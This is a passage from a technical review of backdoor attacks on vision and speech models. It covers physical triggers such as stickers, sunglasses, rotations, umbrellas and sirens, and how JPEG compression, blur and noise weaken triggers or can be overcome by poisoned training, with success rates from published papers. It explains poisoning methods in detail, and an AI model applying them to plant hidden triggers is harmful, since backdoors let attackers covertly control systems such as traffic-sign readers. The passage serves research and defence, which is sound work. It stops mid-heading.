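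The researchers turned this weakness into a defence that changes every image before the model classifies it. One version flips the image left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. Neither requires the defender to know the trigger or alter the model.

They then strengthened the attack by flipping, shrinking and padding the poisoned samples at random during training. If $A$ is a random transformation and $T$ is the trigger function as before, the attacker minimises:

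$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(A(T(x))),\,t\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_A$ means the average over the permitted transformations. Computing the full average would take too long, so the researchers drew one transformation at random each time they used a poisoned image.

The table gives the 2021 attack success rates for VGG-19, one of the two architectures. The clean-label attack is the one by Turner and colleagues.

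| Attack | Image unchanged | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels and padded | Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| BadNets, transformed in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended (watermark) | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended, transformed in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
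| Clean-label, transformed in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

Shrinking images by four pixels reduced the success rate of every ordinary attack to a few percent. It also lowered clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 87.6% for the model with the BadNets patch. Mirroring images had no effect on the clean-label attack because its trigger is symmetrical. Training on transformed triggers restored the success rate to above 90% in all the shrinking tests, so the defence works mainly against attackers who have not prepared for it.

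The paper's last test is the most relevant to cameras. The researchers printed some poisoned CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained on transformed patches gave the target label for every photograph, while the ordinary backdoored model did not. The paper shows only a few photographs and gives no success rate.

These results are only indirect evidence about invisible triggers. The tests of position, colour and printing used a visible patch, and the Blended watermark, which covers the whole image, was tested under digital transformations but not printed. Since a small shift can defeat a plain grey square, a much fainter pattern is unlikely to do better without similar preparation, but these experiments did not test that.

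### Faint triggers that might get through

Guo and Qian's simulation of photography included two triggers designed to be invisible, WaNet and ISSBA. Following the method of Li and colleagues, they flipped, rotated and recoloured the image files without printing them. WaNet's success rate on four architectures was between 10.3% and 15.0%, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. ISSBA's was at least 99.0% on all four.

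WaNet relies on one secret warp that moves most pixels by less than their own width. Rotating a 32-pixel-wide image by five degrees moves its corners by about two pixels, which is enough to obscure the warp. ISSBA's encoder instead leaves traces across the whole image that appear to survive a small rotation.

The simulation also produced an odd result on the VGG11 architecture, where ISSBA succeeded only 21.7% of the time without the transformations but 99.2% with them. Something other than robustness to a change of angle evidently affected these figures.

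ISSBA takes its encoder from StegaStamp. Wei and colleagues describe StegaStamp's messages as robust to the damage that printing and photography cause, so StegaStamp-style triggers are good candidates for an invisible pattern on paper. But ISSBA's classifier is trained on undamaged files, unlike StegaStamp's decoder, which was trained on damaged copies. The classifier may therefore rely on fine traces that the decoder ignores and printing removes.

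Wei and colleagues measured the success rates of this kind of trigger on edited files, so their results don't show whether it works in front of a camera. Testing this directly would mean printing pictures with hidden strings, photographing the prints and giving the photographs to the backdoored classifier. Even if the trigger still worked, the attacker would need a complete printed picture to carry it, which on a road would mean replacing the face of the sign.

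### The camera as the trigger

Guo and Qian used the marks that a camera leaves on its own photographs as the trigger, so no added pattern has to survive being photographed. Sensor defects, white balance, compression and the software that fills in missing colours all leave slight regularities, which other researchers had already used to identify the source of a picture. The backdoored model gives the target label to photographs from one particular phone and classifies photographs from other phones correctly. The attacker changes labels in the training data but never edits any pixels.

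The researchers took 20,000 photographs of ten kinds of object with ten phones. They added 1,500 photographs of other objects to check that the backdoor responded to the phone rather than the object. An ordinary classifier relies mainly on the contents of a picture, so changing the labels was not enough to make it detect the phone reliably. The researchers therefore trained a network to recognise the chosen phone, built that network's features into a specially designed classifier, and trained a standard classifier to imitate that one. An attacker who only supplies data could not carry out these steps.

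In 2023, the backdoor's success rate on new photographs of the ten kinds of object ranged from 90.7% to 99.8% across four standard architectures. On the chosen phone's 150 photographs of other objects, it ranged from 94.9% to 99.9%. Clean accuracy was at most 1.4 percentage points lower than in a model without the backdoor. This is the clearest exception to the rule that invisible triggers fail in front of a camera, because nobody can see the trigger and it works on unedited photographs.

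However, the ten phones were all different models, so the experiment could not determine whether the classifier had learned marks specific to one handset or marks from the image software shared across its product line. In the second case, anyone with the same model of phone could activate the backdoor. The attacker also has to take the picture with the right phone, which is possible when a service accepts people's own photographs but not when a car films the road with its own camera.

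### Ordinary objects that nobody suspects

The other triggers with good results in camera tests are visible. One example is a pair of sunglasses, which a person can see but has no reason to connect with a mistake by the model. Such a trigger does not depend on faint pixel changes, so camera noise and small differences in brightness interfere with it less.

Wenger and colleagues tested seven such objects in 2020: dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without the triggers. They gave the poisoned photographs the target label and trained face-recognition models to tell the ten people apart.

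The attacks generally required poisoning 15% to 25% of the whole training set. At 25%, attacks using any object except the earrings succeeded at least 98% of the time on the VGG16 architecture and at least 81% of the time on two others. These shares are large, but the dataset was so small that 25% was only about 140 photographs. In another experiment, the attacker contributed photographs of ten people to a dataset of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of that contribution. Attacks using sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, but those using white tape succeeded only 68% of the time.

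The earrings had an attack success rate of just 69% on VGG16 and lowered clean accuracy to 92%. The researchers attributed this to the earrings' position, because a map of each image region's influence on the model showed that the face mattered most and its edges mattered little. When they edited the photographs to put the earrings on the face, the success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the rate fell from 99% to 81%.

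The researchers' training method probably made the backdoors more robust. They flipped all the training photographs at random, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height. This closely resembles the deliberate preparation in the 2021 patch experiments. Developers often do the same when they have few images, so a model's owner could make a physical backdoor more robust without knowing it exists.

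Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs did little to stop the attacks. With the two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, attack success stayed high even where clean accuracy had visibly dropped. The attacker did not necessarily need photographs of the real objects for training, since models trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to people wearing real ones. Chen and colleagues had needed such photographs in 2017, so training on digitally added objects may not work for every object and system.

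These triggers also made the poisoned photographs hard to find. Spectral signatures detected only 41% to 45% of them, and retraining without the flagged photographs lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. Wenger and colleagues found that the poisoned photographs activated many of the same neurons as clean ones, and suggested that the model already had features for such familiar objects.

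### Tilted signs, stickers and umbrellas

In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a 16-degree rotation as the trigger instead of an object. They rotated 5% of the training images by that angle and gave them the target label, then rotated the others by random angles of up to ten degrees and kept their labels. The backdoor succeeded 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on German traffic signs.

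They also photographed real traffic signs with an iPhone. The model classified every sign at the chosen angle as a speed limit of 30 and labelled the signs at other angles correctly. They do not report how many photographs they took. In the digital tests, angles close to 16 degrees sometimes activated the backdoor too, so a bent post or a carelessly held phone might activate it by accident.

Printed stickers have been less reliable. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. They printed the visible triggers of six attacks and stuck them on fruit, crockery, food packaging and other objects. They photographed the objects with two phones, varying the light, distance and angle, and sometimes bent or partly covered the stickers. The table leaves out one attack that barely worked even in digital files.

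| Trigger | Success in digital files | Success with photographed stickers |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 17.9% |
| TrojVQA | 98.3% | 16.0% |
| BadEncoder | 89.0% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.0% |

The BadCLIP++ trigger looks like a QR code, which people expect to see on packaging, and the attacker pastes it at random positions in the poisoned images. It still failed on about a third of the photographs. Its predecessor, BadCLIP, ties its trigger closely to the model's representation of the target, yet it did worse than the plain BadNets patch once printed. A trigger that is effective in the model does not necessarily survive being printed and photographed, and the near-perfect success rates in digital files did not predict which stickers would work.

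In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used an everyday scene, a person under an umbrella, as the trigger for an attack on an object detector, a model that draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. The attacker changes only the annotations of the training images. Wherever an umbrella's box is wider than a person's box and covers its top edge, the attacker either relabels the person as a stop sign or deletes the person's box. This affected 1,779 images, 1.5% of the training set.

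The researchers tested the backdoor on nine phone videos with about 17,000 frames. In six, they varied the light, angle and distance, up to 17 metres. Average success was between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the detector and on whether the backdoor was meant to mislabel the person or make them disappear. In the other three videos, where the umbrella moved about, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 98.0%. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and those three videos featured only two people and two umbrellas, so the evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of frames.

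Lighting affects the relative position of two boxes much less than it affects the colour of a sticker, which helps to explain the high success rates. But the boundary of the trigger is vague, and the backdoor also responded, on average, to between 0.5% and 3.9% of frames in which the umbrella was in the wrong position, and to 11% in the worst case.

A bigger drawback is that strangers carrying umbrellas can also trigger the backdoor. The attack needs a scene that appears in more than about 0.9% of the training images, and a scene that common is likely to occur without the attacker's help. The owner of a street camera might therefore notice errors on the first rainy day, even though accuracy on the standard test images fell by less than one percentage point.

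### A siren in the background

Hidden sounds have a similar problem, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change a trigger before it reaches the model. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attacked HuBERT, a speech model that developers adapt to tasks such as transcription. Their attacker does not know what task the model will eventually perform, so the backdoor has no target label. Instead, a siren moves the model's internal features towards one fixed pattern regardless of what anyone is saying, which ruins the result. During training, the researchers inserted the siren at random moments so that an attacker would not have to synchronise it with the speech.

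To test the backdoor in a room, they played 204 speech recordings through a loudspeaker one metre from a laptop's microphone. A second loudspeaker played the siren from one metre away on the other side. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

| Model | Speech, as a file | Speech, played aloud | Speech and siren, as a file | Speech and siren, played aloud |
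|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a backdoor | 11.2% | 15.3% | 13.8% | 24.8% |
| With a backdoor | 11.5% | 16.6% | 99.9% | 82.7% |

The siren made transcription harder even for the clean model, but that explains only a small part of the 82.7%. Playing the sounds aloud weakened the backdoor but did not disable it. The trigger was about as loud as the speech, so everyone in the room could hear it, but sirens are common enough that it would not seem suspicious.

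A passing ambulance might therefore also activate the backdoor. To reduce that risk, Yun and colleagues tried a beep followed by a dog's bark. The word error rate was 81.9% with the sounds in that order and 12.5% with the order reversed. They mixed the sounds into audio files, so the result does not show whether a model could tell the two orders apart in a noisy room.

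## Does an invisible trigger survive image compression?

An attacker who can submit a file avoids the lens, the lighting and the printer, but the file may still go through compression. Websites compress uploaded photographs to save space, and people who assemble datasets often store images as JPEG files for the same reason. JPEG is lossy, so the decompressed picture looks like the original but has slightly different pixel values. It saves space mainly by dropping detail that people are unlikely to notice, and most invisible triggers consist of such detail.

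### What JPEG does to a block of pixels

A JPEG encoder works in five steps:

1. It separates brightness from colour. Each pixel gets one brightness value, a weighted average of its red, green and blue, and two values that describe its colour. The encoder usually stores the colour values at half the resolution, because people see fine detail in colour poorly.
2. It cuts each of these three layers into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
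3. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, which turns the 64 values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to the finest alternation that fits in the block.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into the file without further loss.

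If $f(x,y)$ is the value at position $(x,y)$ in the block, the coefficient for the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ is:

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $C(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and $C$ is 1 for every other frequency. Zeng and colleagues used this transform to look for triggers. To open the file, a decoder multiplies each stored number by its step size and reverses the transform. Rounding causes nearly all the damage. A coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero, and the decoder cannot recover it.

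The steps are larger for high frequencies. In the example table from the JPEG standard, which common software uses for brightness at quality 50, the step is 16 for the flat tone and 99 for the finest pattern. Higher quality settings shrink all the steps, to about a tenth of these sizes at quality 95.

### A trigger that rounds to zero

The static perturbation of Liao and colleagues, for example, raises one pixel in every two-by-two block by 10 levels in red, green and blue, so brightness rises by 10 at those pixels and the two colour layers do not change. The table shows the pattern's four largest coefficients in an 8-by-8 block, and what remains of them after compression if the block is otherwise an even mid-grey.

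| Wave | Coefficient | Step at quality 50 | Left at quality 50 | Step at quality 95 | Left at quality 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tone | 20.0 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Finest, left to right | 18.1 | 61 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Finest, top to bottom | 18.1 | 72 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Finest in both directions | 16.4 | 99 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At quality 50, every coefficient except the flat tone rounds to zero, including the smaller ones that the table leaves out. The dots disappear and the block becomes two levels brighter. Blocks of other shades brighten by two or four levels, with an average of 2.5. Ordinary photographs differ in brightness by far more than that, so a classifier can learn little from this change. At quality 95, the dots survive almost intact.

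The trigger can survive in a textured block. If the photograph already has a coefficient of 40 at the finest frequency, adding 16.4 takes it past the halfway point of 49.5, so the encoder rounds it up to one full step of 99. The trigger then appears in the decompressed image at several times its original strength. Such large coefficients are rare at the finest frequencies, so in most blocks the encoder still stores zero.

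Text hidden in the last binary digits of pixel values is even less likely to survive. It typically changes a coefficient by about one level or less, while the smallest step in the quality-50 table is 10.

### Triggers designed around human eyesight

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced FTrojan, which plants a trigger directly in an image's frequency coefficients. FTrojan separates brightness from colour, as JPEG does, and changes only the colour. It cuts the two colour layers into blocks of 32 by 32 values, raises one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient in each block, and converts the result back into ordinary pixels. The trigger appears as a faint coloured ripple over the whole picture. In the paper's tests, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.56 percentage points.

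FTrojan puts its trigger in colour because people notice changes in colour less than changes in brightness. JPEG's designers relied on the same weakness when they let encoders store colour at half resolution and round it coarsely, so the trigger sits where JPEG discards the most. Wang, Yao and colleagues added the middle-frequency ripple in case a filter for high frequencies erased the finer one.

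BppAttack, which Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) introduced, exploits another limit of eyesight. The attack rounds each colour value to the nearest of 32 levels:

$$T(x) = \frac{255}{31}\;\text{round}\!\left(\frac{31\,x}{255}\right)$$

The attack rounds pixel values, so 138 and 142 both become 140. Rounding alone can leave visible bands in a smooth sky, so the attack also uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. In a 2022 test, 40 people misjudged 49.4% of the pictures, about what guessing would produce, compared with 30.9% for WaNet's slight warp.

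BppAttack's changes are so small that models had trouble learning them through ordinary training. The attacker therefore controls the training and adds images with other small perturbations, which teach the model to respond only to the reduced colours. With this training, the attack succeeded 99.91% of the time on CIFAR-10. Compression removes what makes the trigger distinctive, because a decompressed picture no longer contains only 32 levels of each colour, and JPEG rounds away the fine alternation between pixels that makes up most of the dithering.

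### Compressing the whole dataset

The most thorough test is *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, by Li, Chen and Chen. In it, an attacker releases a poisoned dataset, which is compressed on its way to the victim. The victim decompresses the clean and poisoned images and trains a classifier on them. The attacker has no influence over the training. The test images are compressed too.

Their main experiments used learned compression, in which one neural network turns a picture into a short list of rounded numbers and another rebuilds the picture from it. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10. FTrojan poisoned 5% of the whole training set, BppAttack 20% and WaNet 10%.

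| Classifier | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.1% | 16.2% | 51.3% |
| SENet | 11.1% | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.7% | 13.1% | 16.7% |

If the count includes pictures already in the target class, a model without a backdoor would score about 10%, so FTrojan had almost no effect. On German traffic signs with ResNet-18, the rates were 30.6% for FTrojan, 42.3% for BppAttack and 72.3% for WaNet.

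Plain JPEG gave nearly the same results as the learned method. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FTrojan succeeded 10.8% of the time, BppAttack 43.9% and WaNet 73.3%. JPEG 2000 and two other learned compressors came within a few points of these figures, so the failures do not depend on one file format. When the researchers removed the high frequencies from triggered test images without compressing them, success rates again fell sharply.

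These figures do not isolate the effect of compression. In the original BppAttack and WaNet papers, the attacker had full control over training, which releasing a dataset does not give. That difference may explain some of BppAttack's fall from 99.9%.

The failed attacks also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.6% without poisoning, 88.0% with BppAttack and 84.7% with WaNet. This is probably because compression leaves a poisoned sample looking much like an ordinary picture with a wrong label, so the model learns some of the wrong labels instead of linking them to the trigger. An owner who tracks accuracy might notice a nine-point drop but wouldn't know its cause.

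### Why a warp survives better than a ripple

Because WaNet slightly shifts what is already in the picture, the change it makes depends on the content. Suppose that a picture contains a wave of light and dark with amplitude $A$ that repeats every $P$ pixels. Shifting it by $d$ pixels changes the brightness by at most:

$$2A\,\sin\frac{\pi d}{P}$$

Shifting a gentle wave with an amplitude of 40 levels and a period of 16 pixels by a quarter of a pixel changes the brightness by up to about four levels, less than half the height of the dots in the static pattern. But the change is also a slow wave, and JPEG rounds slow waves in small steps. If the change lines up well with the block, its coefficient is about 22. The rounding step at quality 50 is 11, so two full steps survive.

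When a warp shifts an image's pixels, fine detail changes more than coarse detail for the same shift, but photographs contain less fine detail. These effects partly cancel out, so the warp changes both low and high frequencies. Compression removes the high-frequency changes but leaves some of the low-frequency ones. This fits with Li, Chen and Chen, who describe the warp as less sensitive to compression but still partly dependent on high frequencies.

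Whether a trigger still works after compression depends partly on the classifier. WaNet succeeded 77.6% of the time with ResNet-18 but only 16.7% with MobileNetV2. Both classifiers trained on images from the same compressor, so the amount of warp left in the files does not explain the difference. ResNet-18 evidently learned from the remaining warp, while MobileNetV2 mostly did not.

Clean-label attacks did badly after compression. On traffic signs with ResNet-18, Narcissus succeeded 17.3% of the time after learned compression, and SAA, which computes its perturbations by matching the model's gradients, succeeded 10.0% of the time. Both attacks use small, finely detailed perturbations.

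### Compression before training and compression at test time

Compression can disrupt an attack during training or at test time, with different consequences. If the owner compresses the training images, the model never sees the intact trigger. It may still learn whatever is left of it, which will also be present when the attacker later submits a triggered image. If only the test images are compressed, the model has learned to respond to a pattern that those images no longer contain.

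Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the second case in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 8% of the whole set poisoned, using a noise pattern as the trigger. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on uncompressed test images. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the success rate to 6.6%, JPEG 2000 to 6.2%, and WebP, a newer web format, to 4.0%.

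Visible triggers survived compression better. With the word "TEST" printed on the image, 85.6% of attacks still succeeded after JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, and 96.1% on a set of larger face photographs. With the noise pattern, only 11.5% succeeded on the faces. Large letters with solid strokes have much of their energy in low frequencies. Noise spreads its energy evenly across the 64 waves in a JPEG block, and since most of those waves are fine, most of its energy is in fine detail.

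### Training the model to expect compression

Xue and colleagues proposed a remedy for attackers who run the training. The poisoned samples include both triggered images $x_b$ and compressed copies of them, $x_{bc}$, and the training minimises:

$$L = \ell\big(f(x_b),\,t\big) + \ell\big(f(x_{bc}),\,t\big) + \alpha\,D\big(x_b,\,x_{bc}\big)$$

The first two terms train the model to give triggered images the target label with and without compression. In the third, $D$ is the distance between the features that the model's last layers compute for the two versions. Reducing this distance trains the model to treat compressed and intact triggers alike. The model trains on clean images at the same time.

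On CIFAR-10 in 2022, this raised the success rate after JPEG compression from 6.6% to 98.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. On the faces, the success rate rose from 11.5% to 81.8%. When the attacker prepared for JPEG alone, the backdoor still succeeded 67.9% of the time after JPEG 2000 compression and 72.4% after WebP.

These results show that JPEG compression leaves some trace of a noise trigger, since a model can learn to detect it. The ordinary attack had no compressed copies among its poisoned samples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of those copies from that of the third loss term. An attacker who can only supply data could include compressed copies but could not add a term to the victim's loss.

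Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, met the same problem when attacking learned image compressors, which a backdoor can cause to produce very large files or ruined pictures. JPEG compression of the input weakened the triggers of FTrojan, LIRA and the team's own earlier attack. To counter this, they moved the trigger to frequencies that such processing affects less and trained the model further on processed triggers. The attacker must be able to replace the victim's encoder network.

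An attacker without control over training can instead compute a trigger that is more likely to survive compression. Li, Chen and Chen placed a simulated compressor between the Narcissus trigger and the surrogate model, so that the calculation favoured changes that compression would preserve. On traffic signs, the success rate rose from 23.5% to 67.5%. With a different learned compressor, the same trigger succeeded only 11.1% of the time. The attacker must therefore know, or guess, which compressor will be used on the victim's data.

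### Steering where the encoder spends its bits

Li, Chen and Chen mainly propose manipulating the encoder, without changing the victim's training or decoder. Many compression formats let an encoder store some regions of a picture more accurately than others. For instance, a news agency might keep a face sharp and let the background blur. The resulting file is valid, so any standard decoder can open it.

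One of their methods rescues existing triggers by finding where the fine detail of a triggered picture lies and making the encoder preserve those areas. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised attack success from 12.5% to 94.9% for FTrojan, from 44.2% to 96.2% for BppAttack and from 77.6% to 98.4% for WaNet. The victim's training was the same as before, so ordinary training can learn these triggers when they survive compression. This removes most of the doubt about why the earlier attacks failed. The clean-label attacks recovered only partly, to 50.3% for Narcissus and 45.2% for SAA.

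However, the recovered attacks do not rely on the original trigger alone. When the researchers left the trigger out but kept the uneven compression, the traffic-sign models still gave the target label for 41% to 48% of images. The uneven sharpness has evidently become a trigger as well, which the researchers had tried to prevent by compressing the clean training images with similar maps of important regions. They nevertheless concluded that the method mainly preserves the original trigger.

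Rescued triggers also make files larger. With one learned compressor, the average traffic-sign file grew 31%, from 0.79 to 1.04 kibibytes, when it carried a rescued FTrojan trigger. That conflicts with the researchers' own requirement that poisoned files have a normal size, and a defender could look for the increase.

Their other method uses uneven sharpness as the whole trigger, without adding a pattern to the pixels. The encoder divides the image into a checkerboard and stores alternate squares at higher and lower quality, while clean images have even quality throughout. When 5% of the whole training set was poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on every dataset and classifier in the main tests, and clean accuracy stayed within about 0.4 points of the unpoisoned model's. With plain JPEG, success ranged from 97.2% to 100%. At a 2% poisoning rate, success was still 98.9%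 on CIFAR-10. JPEG files grew by only 2.5%, and people who judged whether pictures were genuine did no better than chance.

Both methods require the attacker to produce the final compressed files for the training data and for each image that should activate the backdoor. The attacker does not need to compress everyone else's images. On traffic signs, the attack's success hardly changed when the researchers replaced the clean training images with uncompressed ones.

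### A second round of compression

When a website recompresses every upload, the attacker doesn't control the final encoding. Li, Chen and Chen tested this on traffic sign images by adding a JPEG step after the attacker's own compression.

| Trigger | No second compression | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, rescued by the encoder | 89.3% | 25.6% | 17.9% | 10.8% |
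| Uneven sharpness, 2 by 2 squares | 100% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 79.6% |
| Uneven sharpness, 8 by 8 squares | 100% | 96.6% | 88.9% | 73.3% |

The rescued FTrojan trigger did not survive even at quality 90. A trigger based on uneven sharpness survives much better, because a second encoder can reduce detail in the sharper squares but can't restore what the first encoder removed from the blurrier ones. Strong compression used as a defense also reduces accuracy on clean images, which fell by 6.4 to 9.1 percentage points at quality 50.

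Larger squares survived better but were easier for software to detect. The researchers trained a simple detector on the images' frequencies and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of triggered images it catches and the share of clean images it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. When trained and tested on the same trigger, the detector scored 86.9% for the 2-by-2 pattern, 71.0% for the 8-by-8 pattern and 58.7% for the rescued FTrojan. A detector trained on the 8-by-8 pattern scored 60.5% on the 2-by-2 pattern and 52.5% on FTrojan.

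Even at the best of these scores, the detector would produce more false alarms than correct detections if only 5% of a dataset carried the trigger. But it was a linear model, about the simplest kind, so its weak results do not show that a better detector would fail.

Li, Chen and Chen offer no dedicated defence against triggers that an encoder creates. All their pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, so each contained only 64 JPEG blocks, and each square of the 8-by-8 pattern was the size of one block. In a photograph with thousands of blocks, a weak remainder repeated in each would give a classifier more evidence, but the classifier would usually shrink the photograph first. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

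### Coarser patterns and larger changes

Other recent tests also suggest that the scale of a pattern matters. The trigger in *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 10 levels. On CIFAR-10, this clean-label attack succeeded 95.7% of the time with only 20 poisoned samples, or 0.04% of the whole set. JPEG compression at qualities 50, 75 and 85 reduced the success rate to below 1%. At quality 95, the rate was 44.8%, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised it to 89.2%.

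The researchers then made each square of the checkerboard two pixels wide. At the original strength, this version succeeded 3.1% of the time at quality 50, 23.9% at quality 75 and 47.5% at quality 85. Doubling the strength raised these rates to 52.7%, 94.6% and 98.4%. The researchers had also increased the number of poisoned samples from 20 to 100, so the improvement over the fine pattern can't be attributed to the wider squares alone. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the fine pattern again failed at qualities 50 to 85, while the coarse one succeeded between 20.7% and 40.8% of the time at its original strength.

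The fine pattern fails more completely at quality 85 than rounding would predict. Its largest coefficient in an even block is about 66, four times that of the static dots, and the quantization step for that frequency is only 30. The encoder would store two steps, or 60, and keep most of the pattern. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of high frequencies, but that does not explain why a coefficient this large would be lost. The result is evidence that compression can defeat the attack, but how it does so at such a high quality remains unclear.

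ISSBA, a learned steganographic trigger, can survive JPEG compression in some models. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, a 2024 paper on backdoors that stay dormant until the victim trains the model further, tests it at three compression strengths. Once active, the backdoor succeeded 95% to 96% of the time in one model at all three strengths, but only 8% to 19% of the time in another. ISSBA's pixel changes can be large, which gives compression more to remove. The difference between the two models resembles WaNet's results and again suggests that the classifier affects whether a trigger survives.

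*FIGhost* (2025) used fluorescent ink on traffic signs, which glows under ultraviolet light. The researchers compressed all the images with JPEG before training on them. The attack succeeded at least 96.2% of the time in two object detectors and two vision-language models, almost exactly as often as without compression. The ink is hard to see until someone lights it, but the glow in the photograph is a large change in colour and brightness, which JPEG is designed to keep.

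## What do noise, blurring, resizing and generative cleaning do to a trigger?

Compression damages triggers as a side effect, but a defender can also change images on purpose before they reach the model. In 2018, Liao and colleagues tested two simple changes against their own static and adaptive perturbations. One added a random amount between −20 and 20 levels to every pixel value. The other was a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the five-by-five block around it.

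The blur cut the adaptive trigger's success rate by 34.6% but hardly affected the static one. The noise had little effect on either trigger. Each treatment lowered clean accuracy by roughly 1%.

The static trigger changed pixels by up to 10 levels and the adaptive one by up to 6. The researchers chose these limits because both triggers then succeeded about equally often, close to 88% of the time. The adaptive trigger therefore still worked more than half the time after blurring. Liao and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker who knew about the blur could poison the training data with blurred images, though they reported no test of this.

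### Why random noise does so little

A very simple classifier shows how noise of 20 levels can leave a trigger of 6 levels intact. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight of either +1 or −1, and adds up the results to get its score for the target label. The most effective trigger with a maximum change of 6 raises every value that has a weight of +1 by 6 and lowers all the others by 6. Each change then adds 6 to the score, for a total of 6 × 3,072 = 18,432.

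The noise changes most values by more than the trigger does, but its changes largely cancel out, as sensor noise does against hidden text. The standard deviation of the total is:

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{3}}\,\sqrt{3072} = 640$$

So the noise typically moves the score only a twenty-ninth as much as the trigger does, even though its L2 norm is nearly twice as large. To cancel the trigger, the noise would have to lower most of the values the trigger raised and raise most of those it lowered, which random noise practically never does.

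A blur is not random. It averages neighbouring pixels, so it always removes fine detail and always leaves coarse patterns. Suppose the positive and negative weights form vertical stripes, and the trigger matches them. A common five-by-five Gaussian filter weights neighbouring columns in the ratio 1:4:6:4:1. Away from the edges of the image, it has this effect:

| Width of each stripe | Share of the trigger left | Change in the target label's score |
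|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0% | 0 |
| 2 pixels | 25% | 4,608 |
| 4 pixels | 62.5% | 11,520 |
| 8 pixels | 81.3% | 14,976 |

All four triggers change every pixel value by 6 levels. Noise would affect them equally, and only the blur affects them differently. This fits Liao and colleagues' explanation that blurring damages the adaptive trigger's structure until it no longer pushes images over the boundary to the target label.

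The result for their static trigger is harder to explain. This filter would flatten the trigger's dots into a faint, even brightening, as resizing does, yet the success rate hardly changed. The model may have learned to use the brightening after all, or the blur may have been too weak to do this; the paper gives the filter's size but not its strength.

### Can a trigger be both small and robust?

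*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* sets out an apparent contradiction in expecting a backdoored model's answers to survive every change as small as the trigger. Call the trigger's change to the image $\delta$. If the model keeps giving the target label to the triggered image after any change as small as $\delta$, it must also do so after someone subtracts $\delta$. But that subtraction restores the clean image, which the model is supposed to label correctly. Conversely, if the model's answer on a clean image survives every change as small as $\delta$, adding the trigger won't change it either, and the backdoor never activates.

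The paper's answer is that a useful trigger has to survive most small changes, not all of them. It defines robustness as a probability:

$$P\big(f(T(x)+r) = t\big) \;\ge\; 1-\eta, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is a disturbance no larger than $\varepsilon$, and $\eta$ is a small number. Subtracting the trigger is just one of a vast number of disturbances, so the model can respond to it without breaking the rule. According to the paper, this would be impossible in a space with few dimensions but is normal in one with many.

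With the simple classifier and a two-pixel picture, a random change of the same length as the trigger undoes at least half of the trigger's effect a third of the time, because it only has to point within 60 degrees of the opposite direction. In a picture with 3,072 values, a random change of that length typically adds or removes less than 2% of the effect.

A small trigger can therefore be robust to random disturbances, such as sensor noise in a well-aligned photograph. Blurring, resizing and JPEG compression are more likely to disable a trigger made of fine detail, because they remove fine detail from every image and so come close to reversing the change that the trigger made.

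### What a guarantee would require

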